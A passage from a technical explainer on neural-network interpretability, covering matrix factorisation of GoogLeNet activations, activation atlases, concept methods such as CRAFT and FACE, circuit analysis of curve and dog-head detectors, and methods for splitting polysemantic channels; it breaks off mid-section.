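Group 1 is (1, 1, 0), an equal mixture of ear and fur, and group 2 is (0, 0, 1), which is grass alone. The second row is 4 × (1, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 4, 0), and the other two rows can also be reproduced exactly. A researcher can show each group as a map of its strengths over the photograph, next to an image optimised for its mixture of channels.

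The researcher chooses the number of groups. With one group, the method minimises error by keeping the dog, which accounts for 40 of the 49 units of squared activation, and dropping the lawn. With three, it could split group 1 into separate ear and fur groups and still fit exactly. The published code, a notebook for the Lucid library, uses six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat and five for one of flowers. In mixed4d, six groups reduce 103,488 numbers to 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344.

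The ban on negative numbers prevents groups from cancelling each other out. Without it, the groups (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) would also reproduce the table exactly. The tip of the ear would be the sum of the two, and the lawn would be 1.5 times the first minus 1.5 times the second. Both groups would mix dog with grass, so neither would make a sensible picture. NMF suits GoogLeNet because the network's ReLUs never output negative activations. The constraint usually makes the approximation less efficient, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found in using the method that the groups seemed more independent and meaningful. They give no measurements of this.

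*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) compares the constraints of other methods. Principal component analysis requires the groups to be at right angles, and k-means clustering assigns each row to exactly one group. In the table above, k-means with two groups would replace both ear positions with their average, (3, 3, 0), and lose the difference in strength. It also couldn't describe a position that contains both an ear and grass.

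Even NMF doesn't always give a unique answer. If two positions have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), the groups could be the two channels themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), or the two mixtures, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both pairs fit the activations perfectly without negative numbers. The algorithm's starting point may determine which pair it finds.

The groups apply only to the photograph that produced them. A second photograph might show a hairless ear, with activations (3, 0, 0). The old groups' closest approximation is (1.5, 1.5, 0), which adds fur that isn't there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore computes new groups for every image, so the first group in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

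Factorising the activations groups neurons that were active together, whether or not they affected the network's output. Researchers can also factorise other quantities, such as gradients or attributions, or make the groups in one layer compatible with those in another.

Two channels can be active together for several reasons, all of which would produce the same table. The ear and fur channels may jointly represent one feature, as they might under superposition. They may detect two things that happen to share a position in this photograph. Later layers may also use them for different purposes, such as the ear channel to recognise spaniels and the fur channel to recognise bears. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could remove each channel separately over many photographs and compare which classes lose accuracy, or compare the weights leading out of the two channels. Olah, Satyanarayan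 and colleagues call their interfaces speculative, which seems fair, particularly for the groups.

### A map of the whole layer

Carter and colleagues wanted an overview that didn't depend on one photograph. They made an activation atlas of a GoogLeNet layer as follows:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network. From each, keep the list of activations at one random position, avoiding the edges.
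2. Place the million lists on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map.
4. Average the lists within each cell.
5. Optimise an image for each average. The cell's size can show how many lists it contains.

They also labelled each cell with the class that its activations most supported, according to a linear approximation. They found that 100,000 photographs were often enough.

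One side of the atlas for mixed4c, a middle layer, runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, then sand and water. The other side has text and people. Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". One cell in the later layer mixed5b combines them.

The atlas also led to a testable prediction. Carter and colleagues kept only the activations that mattered to two similar classes and arranged them by which class they favoured. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", one picture on the shark side resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. In mixed5b, the same pattern supported "baseball" even more strongly. This suggested that a baseball might count as evidence for a shark. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer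 became "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it became "baseball".

They found similar cases for two other pairs of classes. The network seemed to treat something that looked like part of a steam locomotive as a scuba diver's air tank, and noodles made a frying pan look more like a wok to it, though less reliably. They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs from the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, or about 50% when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether covering part of the photograph was enough to change the answer.

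This evidence is stronger than that for most visualisations, because the researchers saw the pattern first and then tested its effect on the network's output. However, they hand-picked the patches, tested only one network, and note that many comparisons between classes reveal no such pattern. A plain white ball would be a better comparison for the baseball than a noise patch, because it would show whether the stitching matters. An atlas could also be inaccurate in places and still produce this result, since one good hint is enough to find a patch that works.

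The averaging in step 4 is a bigger problem for reading the rest of the map. If a cell contains dog patches with activations (4, 0) and car patches with (0, 4), its average is (2, 2), which no patch produced. The optimised image may then show a furry car. UMAP should usually keep such different activations apart, but it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and its settings affect the layout. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong grid size can hide important features in the averages.

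They also tried k-means and other clustering methods, which don't depend on the flat map. K-means centres are at least close to groups of real activations, while the grid's averages may not be. They kept the grid partly because its pictures looked more interpretable and partly because users could zoom in on it. The first reason has the same problem as tuning the early methods by eye. Showing a few real patches from each cell, with their distances from the cell's average, would expose the cells whose averages are least representative.

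Like polytopes, an atlas also can't show how patterns combine. It shows only the combinations that were common in the sample, each in its own place. Carter and colleagues thought factorisation might help recover the separate patterns but hadn't found a way to do it.

### Families sorted by hand

In 2020, Olah's team at OpenAI sorted channels by what they seemed to detect. They went through all 1,056 channels in GoogLeNet's first five layers and placed them in families:

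| Layer | Channels | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors, black-and-white detectors, small circles |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, curves, fur |

A Gabor filter responds to an edge or a few stripes at one angle. *Distill*, a summary of the project in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, notes that 85% of the first layer's filters fall into two families, while the later layer mixed3b has over a dozen families.

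The team looked at optimised pictures, dataset examples, and the weights into and out of each channel, which in principle gives evidence on all three claims about a channel. But they studied some channels in detail and others for only a few minutes, and they describe many families as categories of convenience. Their labels sometimes differed from those from Network Dissection. For instance, one mixed3b channel that matched "cat" best appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

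The best-supported family is the set of curve detectors in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated one detector and rotated them. As the photographs turned, that detector's activation gradually fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. Together, the detectors cover all orientations. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another family, whose members respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. This contrast remained even when the researchers generated varied images optimised to activate each channel.

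Members of these families detect the same kind of feature but are rarely active together. A curve that strongly activates one detector barely activates a detector for the opposite orientation. Gabor filters show this even more clearly because they tend to come in pairs with opposite weights. Ignoring constant terms, if one filter computes max(0, z) at some position, its partner computes max(0, −z), so the two are never both active there. The next layer combines such pairs into complex Gabors, which respond to an edge whichever side is darker.

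Nothing in NMF would favour grouping the two filters in a pair, and it might group one of them with a colour detector that is often active in the same places. Groups found by factorisation therefore show what tends to occur together in images, while families sorted by hand show which channels compute similar things.

Sorting channels into families by hand depends on the sorters' judgment, and it becomes harder in later layers, where many channels have no simple description. A second team could test the families by sorting the same channels without seeing the first team's labels.

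### From one photograph to a whole class

Later researchers applied factorisation to many photographs at once to find groups that hold across photographs. They call these groups concepts, although no one names them in advance. An earlier method, ACE (2019), cut photographs into segments and clustered the segments' activations, so each segment could belong to only one cluster.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) collected the photographs that a network assigned to one class, including any it had misclassified. They cut out crops, enlarged them to full size, and recorded each crop's average activations in a late layer. Each crop's activations formed one row of the matrix, and NMF produced a set of concepts for the class. For "chain saw", these included the engine, the blade, a person's head and jeans. To describe a new photograph, they kept the concepts fixed and solved only for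 their strengths.

If a concept was hard to interpret, they took the 10% of crops where it was strongest and factorised those crops' activations in an earlier layer. This was meant to separate different things that can merge by the later layers. When asked to spot the odd crop out of five, non-experts improved from 61% to 67% accuracy. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

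To estimate how much the network relied on each concept, Fel and colleagues multiplied the concepts' strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1 and ran the altered activations through the rest of the network. They then measured how much of the variation in the output was due to each concept, including its interactions with others. For example, if the output were 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers for two concepts, the first concept would account for 9/10 of the variation. This method tests the network's use of a concept more directly than co-activity does, though some of the altered activations may be unlike any that photographs produce.

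They also tested whether the explanations helped people to predict a network's answers on new photographs. A score of 1 means that people did no better than those who had no explanations:

| Task | Best of six attribution maps | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The first result is impressive, especially as the network had a bias that people could discover. The advantage on leaves is tiny. On foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, so people can be shown recognisable concepts and still misunderstand how the network decides.

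### Do the groups preserve what the network uses?

In the three-position table, a single group captured the dog but not the grass because the dog's activations were larger. If the network's output depended on the grass, this group would fit most of the activations but leave out the ones that determined the output.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found in *FACE* that this happens in practice. For photographs that ResNet-34 classified correctly, they replaced the activations with the versions rebuilt from CRAFT's groups and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", the network still classified only 40% of the photographs correctly.

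FACE adds a second term to the usual error:

½‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL

Here KL measures how much the network's class probabilities change when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones, and λ sets its weight. With this term, all the answers in the ResNet-34 test stayed correct. Removing the most important concepts also did more damage with FACE than with CRAFT, with scores of 0.89 against 0.75 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. This second result is useful independent support, since the first mostly confirms that FACE does what it was optimised to do.

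The choice of objective also changes the concepts. For pictures of people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues argue that FACE's concept is closer to what the network uses, though they didn't test whether people find the new concepts easier to understand. They also varied the number of groups from 5 to 50 and found little improvement beyond about 25, which gives some basis for choosing a number that researchers had often picked by eye.

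Other successors use the same basic idea for different purposes. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses factorised concepts to compare networks. For vision transformers, whose activations can be negative, it uses semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the groups but not in their strengths. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) follows CRAFT to find concepts, then trains a new classifier on a graph of the concepts in each photograph. Its explanations therefore describe the new classifier, and the original network may have used the same concepts differently.

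In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to language models such as Llama 3.1. They found that amplifying a group steered the model's text towards a concept more effectively than using features from sparse autoencoders. Their groups for different weekdays shared a core of neurons and differed in a few others, so a neuron could belong to several groups. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), large-scale systematic comparisons of the two methods are still limited.

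## How are neurons in different layers linked into one account?

Grouping the channels of one layer can show that a photograph contains an ear next to some fur, but not how the network gets from detecting edges to detecting the ear, or what the ear contributes to the label "Labrador retriever". Researchers first linked layers one photograph at a time, using attribution. From 2020 they also published interpretations of the weights between layers, which are the same for every photograph.

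### Attribution between hidden layers

Attribution usually runs from a hidden layer to a class score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also applied it between two hidden layers. If a lower neuron has activation a and a higher one has activation b, the lower neuron's attribution is

a × ∂b/∂a

For a mixture of neurons, the attributions add up.

In the article's interactive diagrams, a reader can click on a channel to see which lower channels contributed most to it and which higher channels it supported most, with an optimised picture for each. Other diagrams do the same for positions in the photograph. GoogLeNet's max pooling fills the gradients used for these position maps with noise and checkerboards, so the researchers shared each pooling step's gradient among its inputs in proportion to their activations, instead of giving it all to the largest, and then cancelled out the checkerboards.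 This makes the maps easier to read, but they no longer show the network's exact gradient.

The researchers acknowledged that other work had found many attribution methods unreliable, and that the whole idea might be flawed if an output depends on how its inputs interact. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), and both a and b are 1. The output is 1 and the gradient for each input is also 1, so each input gets an attribution of 1, and the two attributions add up to twice the output. If we instead switch the inputs on one at a time, starting with a, the output stays at 0 until b is switched on, so b gets all the attribution. In the opposite order, a gets it all. Attribution that depends on the order is called path-dependent.

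This problem disappears before the ReLU, because a + b − 1 is a plain sum in which a and b each contribute 1 and the constant contributes −1, whatever the order. For this reason, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats attribution as most trustworthy between adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear. Over longer distances, the researchers found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution to the input pixels. They based this on their experience with the method and gave no measurements.

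### Groups that fit together

Matrix factorisation within a layer takes no account of the next layer, so a group in one layer may contribute partly to one group above it and partly to another. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore adjusted the factorisation to make the groups compatible:

1. Choose the groups in the higher layer.
2. Compute the attribution from every neuron in the lower layer to each of those groups.
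3. Split each lower activation between the higher groups, in proportion to the absolute values of these attributions.
4. Factorise the enlarged table, which now has one column for each pairing of a channel with a higher group.
5. Add the columns that belong to the same channel, which turns the result back into groups of ordinary channels.

Here is one fur channel that responds equally to a dog and to a shaggy rug:

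| Position | Activation | Attribution to a "dog" group | Attribution to a "rug" group | Activation after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's back | 4 | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Rug | 4 | 0 | 2 | (0, 4) |

This channel's activation is 4 at both positions, so the ordinary method can't distinguish them from this channel alone. After the split, the rows differ, so the factorisation tends to form one group for fur that supports "dog" and another for fur that supports "rug".

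The researchers weren't confident that this was the best way to define compatibility and expected that later work might replace it. One weakness is that step 3 gives the same split whether the attribution to "dog" is 3 or −3, so a channel that counts against the dog could end up in a group that seems to help build it. The groups also still apply to only one photograph.

### Reading the weights

A circuit is a set of units in successive layers together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers could study circuits as closely as biologists study cells.

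Take a unit that receives input from three others, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2. On one photograph the three have activations of 4, 1 and 3. Leaving aside the constant term, the unit's value before its ReLU is

0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6

The three attributions are 2, −1 and 0.6. On another photograph, the activations might be 0, 0 and 8. The result is again 1.6, but now the third unit accounts for all of it. The attributions have changed but the weights haven't, so a circuit can describe how a unit works in general. But a large weight from a unit that rarely fires makes little difference, so the weights alone don't show what happens in practice.

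A list of weights is also meaningless to someone who doesn't know what the lower units respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to working out what a compiled program does. The weights are like the program's instructions, and an optimised picture of each unit serves as a variable name. In 2008, Lee's group had explained units by their strongest inputs, but those inputs were first-layer filters, which are easy to display as images.

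In a convolutional layer, the connection between two channels is a small map of weights, one for each relative position, so a 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights for each lower channel. A positive weight at the top left means the lower channel excites the higher one when the lower channel fires at that position, and a negative weight means it inhibits the higher one. Researchers usually take the lower channels with the largest weights and show each map beside the lower channel's optimised picture.

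A channel in mixed4c that detects cars is part of a simple circuit. Window detectors in the layer below excite it from the upper part of its filter, and wheel detectors excite it from the lower part. *Visualizing Weights* also shows this circuit as a grid of images, one for each position in the filter. The researchers made each image by treating the weights from all the lower channels at that position as a direction and optimising for it. The grid shows windows above wheels. This method works badly if one position responds to several very different things, because a single image has to represent them all.

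The circuit adds to the evidence from a picture of the car channel because we can use it to make predictions. A photograph with wheels above windows should activate the channel much less than an ordinary car does. Setting the wheel weights to zero should make the channel respond to windows alone. Olah and colleagues consider such predictions the main scientific appeal of circuits, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

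The next layer is harder to interpret because it has no comparable car channel. Instead, the car channel's signal goes to several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues see this as superposition. On their account, later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two rarely appear together. This is useful evidence about polysemantic channels, because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them.

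Polysemanticity, where one channel responds to several unrelated features, is also a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight represents 25 possible connections. A positive weight between two dog-and-car channels doesn't by itself show whether the connection helps the network with dogs, with cars, or with only one of them while adding interference to the other.

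### Two paths to a dog's head

Many of GoogLeNet's channels respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. Over three of these layers, the circuit has two mirrored paths, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each path inhibits the other. Later channels respond to a head facing either way.

A simplified version needs only two inputs. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one:

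L = max(0, l − r), R = max(0, r − l), H = L + R

A left-facing head with l = 3 and r = 0 gives H = 3, and a right-facing head with l = 0 and r = 3 gives the same result through the other path. A jumble of parts with l = 3 and r = 3 gives H = 0. The circuit therefore behaves roughly like "one or the other, but not both". The real circuit is less strict, because some parts of the head also influence the later channels without going through either path.

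The positions of the weights fit this reading. Channels for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Where the two paths join, the weights extend from the centre in different directions for left and right, so that the snouts end up at the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent didn't find a cruder solution, such as counting eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement.

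The weights alone don't show how much the network's answers depend on the two paths. When Olah and colleagues published the circuit, they still planned to test their interpretation by editing the weights. A good test would be to disable only the right-facing path, which should lower accuracy on dogs that face right and hardly change it on dogs that face left.

A fair criticism is that the published circuits are hand-picked. Olah and colleagues chose the dog-head circuit because they found it particularly interesting, and a few attractive examples from a network with about 10,000 channels can't show what a typical circuit looks like. They say they expected a mess and kept finding orderly structures, but this is an impression that isn't based on a count.

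Each diagram also leaves out most of the weights. *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of small weights that nobody has time to inspect, and the researchers don't know how much of the explanation these contain, though it could be a lot. A hundred inputs that each have an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 would add 2 to a unit's value, more than the total of 1.6 in the three-input example.

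### Weights across several layers

Some of the most informative connections skip a layer. GoogLeNet often uses a layer of 1 × 1 filters to reduce the number of channels before applying larger filters, which saves computation. The channels in these narrow layers tend to be polysemantic, so it is easier to study how the wider layers on either side are connected.

If W₁ holds the weights into a middle layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the higher layer computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). Dropping the ReLU leaves the product W₂W₁, which *Visualizing Weights* calls the expanded weights. In practice, the paper replaces every nonlinear step with a similar linear one and gets these weights by computing a gradient instead of multiplying the matrices.

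Expanded weights can simplify a circuit. Channel 208 in mixed3b responds to black and white in the centre of its receptive field. Its five strongest inputs in mixed3a all distinguish black and white from colour, but their combined effect isn't obvious from those connections. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that together the inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre.

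Because the method leaves out the ReLU, it can miss a real effect. In the simplified dog-head circuit, l reaches H by one path with a weight of 1 × 1 and by another with a weight of −1 × 1. The expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, as if left-facing heads had no effect on H, yet a left-facing head alone raises H to 3. *Visualizing Weights* found the same problem in a real channel, number 345 in mixed3b, which detects object boundaries by responding to a change between fine texture and smooth areas in either direction. Fine-texture channels two layers below excite it in some contexts and inhibit it in others, so the expanded weights cancel out. The paper suggests looking instead at the gradient between the two units on particular photographs, or finding the largest gradient that any image can produce between them.

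Factorisation can also reduce the number of weights to inspect. For six high-low frequency detectors, two factors explain much of the incoming weights, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas. The six channels combine these factors in different spatial patterns. To view a whole layer quickly, the researchers compress the input channels to three factors and show them as red, green and blue. They found horizontal bands of weights in the last layers of some networks this way, though the method doesn't identify what the bands do. However, a factor can be as polysemantic as a channel, and if each unit has its own factors, it is difficult to combine the results into one picture of the network.

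### Curve detectors, the fullest case

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are probably the most thoroughly studied channels in any image network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them partly to settle an argument about which features networks detect. Most researchers accept that networks detect edges, but many doubt that they have real detectors for ears or faces, and curves are in between. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every connection back to the image.

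Optimised images for these channels always show curves, even when the search includes a diversity term. Drawn curves gave more precise results because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised a channel's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. The channels respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness make little difference.

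The researchers also used drawings of angles to test whether the channels respond to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activates a channel when one of its sides lines up with part of the channel's preferred curve. But the response grows as the corner becomes rounder, which supports the narrower claim that the channels detect curves. The drawings also exposed a weakness, in that changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

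As the rotated photographs showed, different channels respond in turn as a curve rotates, but their coverage isn't completely even. Their preferred orientations leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Channels that respond to two orientations at once help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a layer's activations into learned features, and found curve features in such gaps.

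For this part of the study, the researchers sampled photographs from across the whole activation range of channel 379, which fires in 11% of cases. Strong activations came from curves that closely matched the channel's preferred shape and orientation, and weak ones from flattened or slightly rotated curves. The most negative values before the ReLU came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Someone who looked only at the top images could mistake the channel for a clock detector, because many of them show clocks.

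Cammarata then hand-labelled over 800 images as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve in an opposing orientation, or unrelated, without seeing their activations. When the channel fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But most of the channel's firing is weak, so the researchers also measured how much each kind of image contributed to its average activation. Suppose ten curves each produce an activation of 10 and 90 other things each produce 1. Curves account for only a tenth of the firings, but they contribute 100 of the 190 units of activation, or 53%.

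For channel 379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The researchers call this a conservative measure and attribute much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To check, they multiplied the activations in mixed3a by the weights into channel 379 and optimised an image for the result. The resulting pictures showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. This check is a bit circular, because the channel's strongest inputs are curve and line detectors. A picture of whatever activated them will tend to contain curves, even if a person would find none in the photograph. Labels from a second person would have been better evidence.

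A strong activation is good evidence of a curve, but an image that activates the channel weakly or not at all may still contain one. Most of the images labelled as curves seemed to fall into this second group, though the researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

Each curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. If the simpler detector has a similar orientation, the 5 × 5 map of weights connecting the two is positive along a curve and zero or slightly negative around it. If it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with each detector's preferred orientation. The weights therefore explain why each detector responds to curves and why it prefers one orientation, and they show no obvious second cause of firing.

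*Curve Detectors* treats the step from mixed3a to mixed3b as linear, which would make attribution between the two layers exact. Olah and colleagues point out that these channels lie behind a bottleneck with its own ReLU. The multiplied weights leave out this ReLU, so the argument has a small gap.

The most demanding test of the explanation was to build curve detectors from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had found in GoogLeNet. On drawn curves, the artificial detectors responded much like GoogLeNet's across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the method is enough to produce the behaviour, but the many small weights in GoogLeNet may still have effects, such as a response to fur, that a comparison on drawn curves can't reveal.

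The evidence for the third claim, about what the network uses the channels for, comes from the outgoing weights. Channels in the next layer use the curve detectors to find circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, in the arrangements one would expect. This is good evidence about the next layer, but it doesn't show how much the network's answers depend on curves. Leavitt and Morcos proposed testing that directly by removing the curve detectors and checking whether recognition of round objects suffers most.

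Olah and colleagues claim only that other causes of firing must be rare or weak, which seems right. Few other channels have been studied nearly this closely, though, because the work is slow. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Even at one month for every ten channels, 10,000 channels would take more than 80 years. *Curve Detectors* argues that a few seconds with a family's optimised pictures and dataset examples are usually enough to understand its basics. That may be true of curves, but the experiments in which people predicted activations suggest that first impressions of other channels are less reliable.

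### Do other networks have the same circuits?

The work would be more worthwhile if its results carried over to other networks. Olah and colleagues use the term "universality" for the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. If this is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, they would have to start again with each important network, and might do better to study only a few.

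In 2020 the researchers called their evidence that features recur across networks "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places. Optimised images of curve detectors contain short lines at right angles to the curve. *Curve Detectors* reports these lines in many models, but the researchers could not explain them. In a similar experiment on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective images was a circle with lines sticking out, which the researchers describe as weak evidence that brains do the same.

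Earlier studies had found that neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activations. Olah and colleagues don't regard this as enough to establish universality, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be correlated while doing different jobs. Establishing universality for circuits would require finding matching features in several layers of several networks and then showing that similar weights connect them. The 2020 observations are about separate features, so they don't meet that standard. Low-level features are also the easiest case for universality, since almost any image task requires detecting edges and curves. The dog-head circuit may well be a product of ImageNet's many dog breeds, and it would be of little use in a network trained on images of kitchens and bedrooms.

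### Automating the search

More recent methods trace connections by computer, which reduces both the labour and the opportunity for hand-picking. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, build a separate account of each class from groups of channels. (They say "neuron" for a whole channel.) The procedure runs from the output back towards the pixels:

1. Cut the photographs that the network assigns to the class into patches of several sizes.
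2. Find the 50 patches that most activate the class's output.
3. Score every channel in the layer below by its influence on that output for those patches, and keep the top 16.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each channel kept, layer by layer.
5. Sort each channel's 50 patches into clusters of similar ones, so that a polysemantic channel has several clusters.
6. Put channels with similar clusters into the same group. A channel with several clusters can join several groups.
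7. Connect the groups in neighbouring layers by adding up the influences between their channels.

In principle, the right channels to keep are the ones whose removal most changes what the higher channel responds to. If V is its original set of top patches and V′ is the set after the removal, the measure is

|V ∩ V′| / |V|

A value of 0.2 means that only 10 of the 50 patches are still in the set. There are roughly 10³⁰ ways to choose 16 channels from a layer of 528, too many to try, so Cao and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the gradient as the lower activations rise from zero to their actual values. Suppose the higher channel computes max(0, 2x − 2) and x is 3, so the output is 4. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at x = 3 gives 3 × 2 = 6, which is more than the output. The gradient is 0 as x rises from 0 to 1 and 2 as x rises from 1 to 3, so its average is 4/3,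 and 3 × 4/3 gives the correct total of 4.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. In 15,000 comparisons per layer for each network, the chosen sets of channels almost always changed the top patches at least as much as random sets did, though random sets are a weak baseline. The scores for single channels agreed with the measured effect of removing them, with correlations above 0.6 in every layer and close to 1 in some layers of ResNet50. The agreement was weaker for larger sets.

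Removing the chosen channels from GoogLeNet's second-to-last module also affected the output. Accuracy on the tested classes fell almost to zero, while removing the same number of random channels had little effect. When the researchers instead kept only the chosen channels, accuracy held up far better than with random ones if they kept 16 for each higher channel, but the results were erratic with 4 or 8.

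For 100 randomly selected channels, removing the inputs chosen by NeurFlow changed the top patches more than removing those with the largest weights, the older way of choosing inputs. The average difference in the overlap measure was 0.082 for ResNet50 and 0.013 for GoogLeNet. With 50 patches, that is about four patches for ResNet50 and less than one for GoogLeNet, so the weight diagrams for GoogLeNet probably showed most of the right inputs. NeurFlow's larger advantage is that it also works between layers that aren't adjacent.

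These tests support the choice of channels, but they don't show that the groups mean anything. Another experiment tests both what the groups signal and what the network uses them for, at least for the class "bee". An earlier study of image captions had suggested that ResNet50 associates bees with flower petals. Cao and colleagues found one group of channels for pink petals and another for green backgrounds, both active on most of the photographs that the network had wrongly labelled "bee". When they removed these groups, the network no longer classified the photographs as "bee", whereas removing random channels made a negligible difference. The images whose "bee" score fell most did contain petals or greenery.

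The researchers also had GPT-4o name the groups and describe how groups in one layer form those in the next. It gave a sensible account for "great white shark". But a language model given only example patches can describe a plausible connection even if the network doesn't work that way, so its descriptions still need testing.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the top patches cover only the extreme of each channel's range. The patches also come from a single class, so a channel that responds to both cats and cars will appear to have one meaning in the account of the cat class, where few patches contain cars. This is convenient for explaining how the network recognises cats, but it doesn't show the channel's general role.

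*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from a single image and scores the connections between neurons by sensitivity. This method found 20 separate circuits for one image in ResNet50. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, describes removing connections until only those needed for one category are left. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score for preserving the output unit's function. The circuits for different categories shared from under 1% to over 99% of their connections.

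The score rose as the researchers began removing connections. At its peak, with about 13% of connections left, the median circuit scored 188% of the full network's value. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to manage competition between categories, and that pruning removes the interference. If so, the best-scoring circuit leaves out something the full network does, so a high score isn't enough to show that the two work the same way.

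## Can neurons with several meanings be taken apart?

When a channel responds to both cats and cars, researchers would rather have two units, each with one meaning. One way to get them is to split the channel according to the lower-layer units that drive it. Another is to learn a new set of directions for the whole layer, with more directions than the layer has channels, and use those instead of the channels.

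### Splitting a channel by its inputs

If a channel responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes, different lower units probably drive it in the two cases. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *PURE* to sort the images that activate a channel, which they call a "neuron". For each of the 100 images that most activated the channel, they computed the attribution (activation times gradient) from every unit in the layer below. They then sorted the 100 lists of attributions into two clusters with k-means.

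Suppose a channel adds the outputs of a fur unit and a line unit. A dog image gives attributions of 3 for fur and 0.2 for lines, and a maze image gives 0.1 and 3.1. The channel's activation is 3.2 for both, so only the attributions distinguish the two images. Clustering the attributions separates them, and each cluster counts as a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearer to its attributions.

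The method found separate clusters for lipstick and boars in one ResNet channel. In another, the clusters were white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which seem more like two facets of one meaning. K-means would split even a channel that had only one meaning.

An older method clusters the activations of the channel's own layer, which reflect everything in the photograph. One channel in ResNet-101 responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the older method treated its images as different because some contained boats or aeroplanes. PURE's attributions mostly leave out such objects. PURE's clusters were purer than the older method's in three ResNets, as measured by CLIP image similarity. Dreyer and colleagues assumed that this measure matches human judgements, and they list human feedback as future work.

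PURE doesn't change the network, so it can't affect accuracy. But it also doesn't create new units that a researcher could optimise an image for. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) rewired the network to create such units.

They first looked for channels in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer that supported at least two classes. For each class, they averaged the attributions from the layer below to the channel. They counted a channel as polysemantic if the two averages had a cosine similarity below 0.5. For channel 1660, which supports "digital clock" and "cauliflower", the similarity was 0.47.

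They replaced each such channel with three copies. For channel 1660, the clock copy leaves out the connections from lower channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy leaves out those that matter mainly for clocks. Both copies keep the connections that belong to neither class in particular, which would count twice in the total. The third copy has only these shared connections, and the network subtracts it so that they count once.

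In this simplified version, the original channel adds up three inputs:

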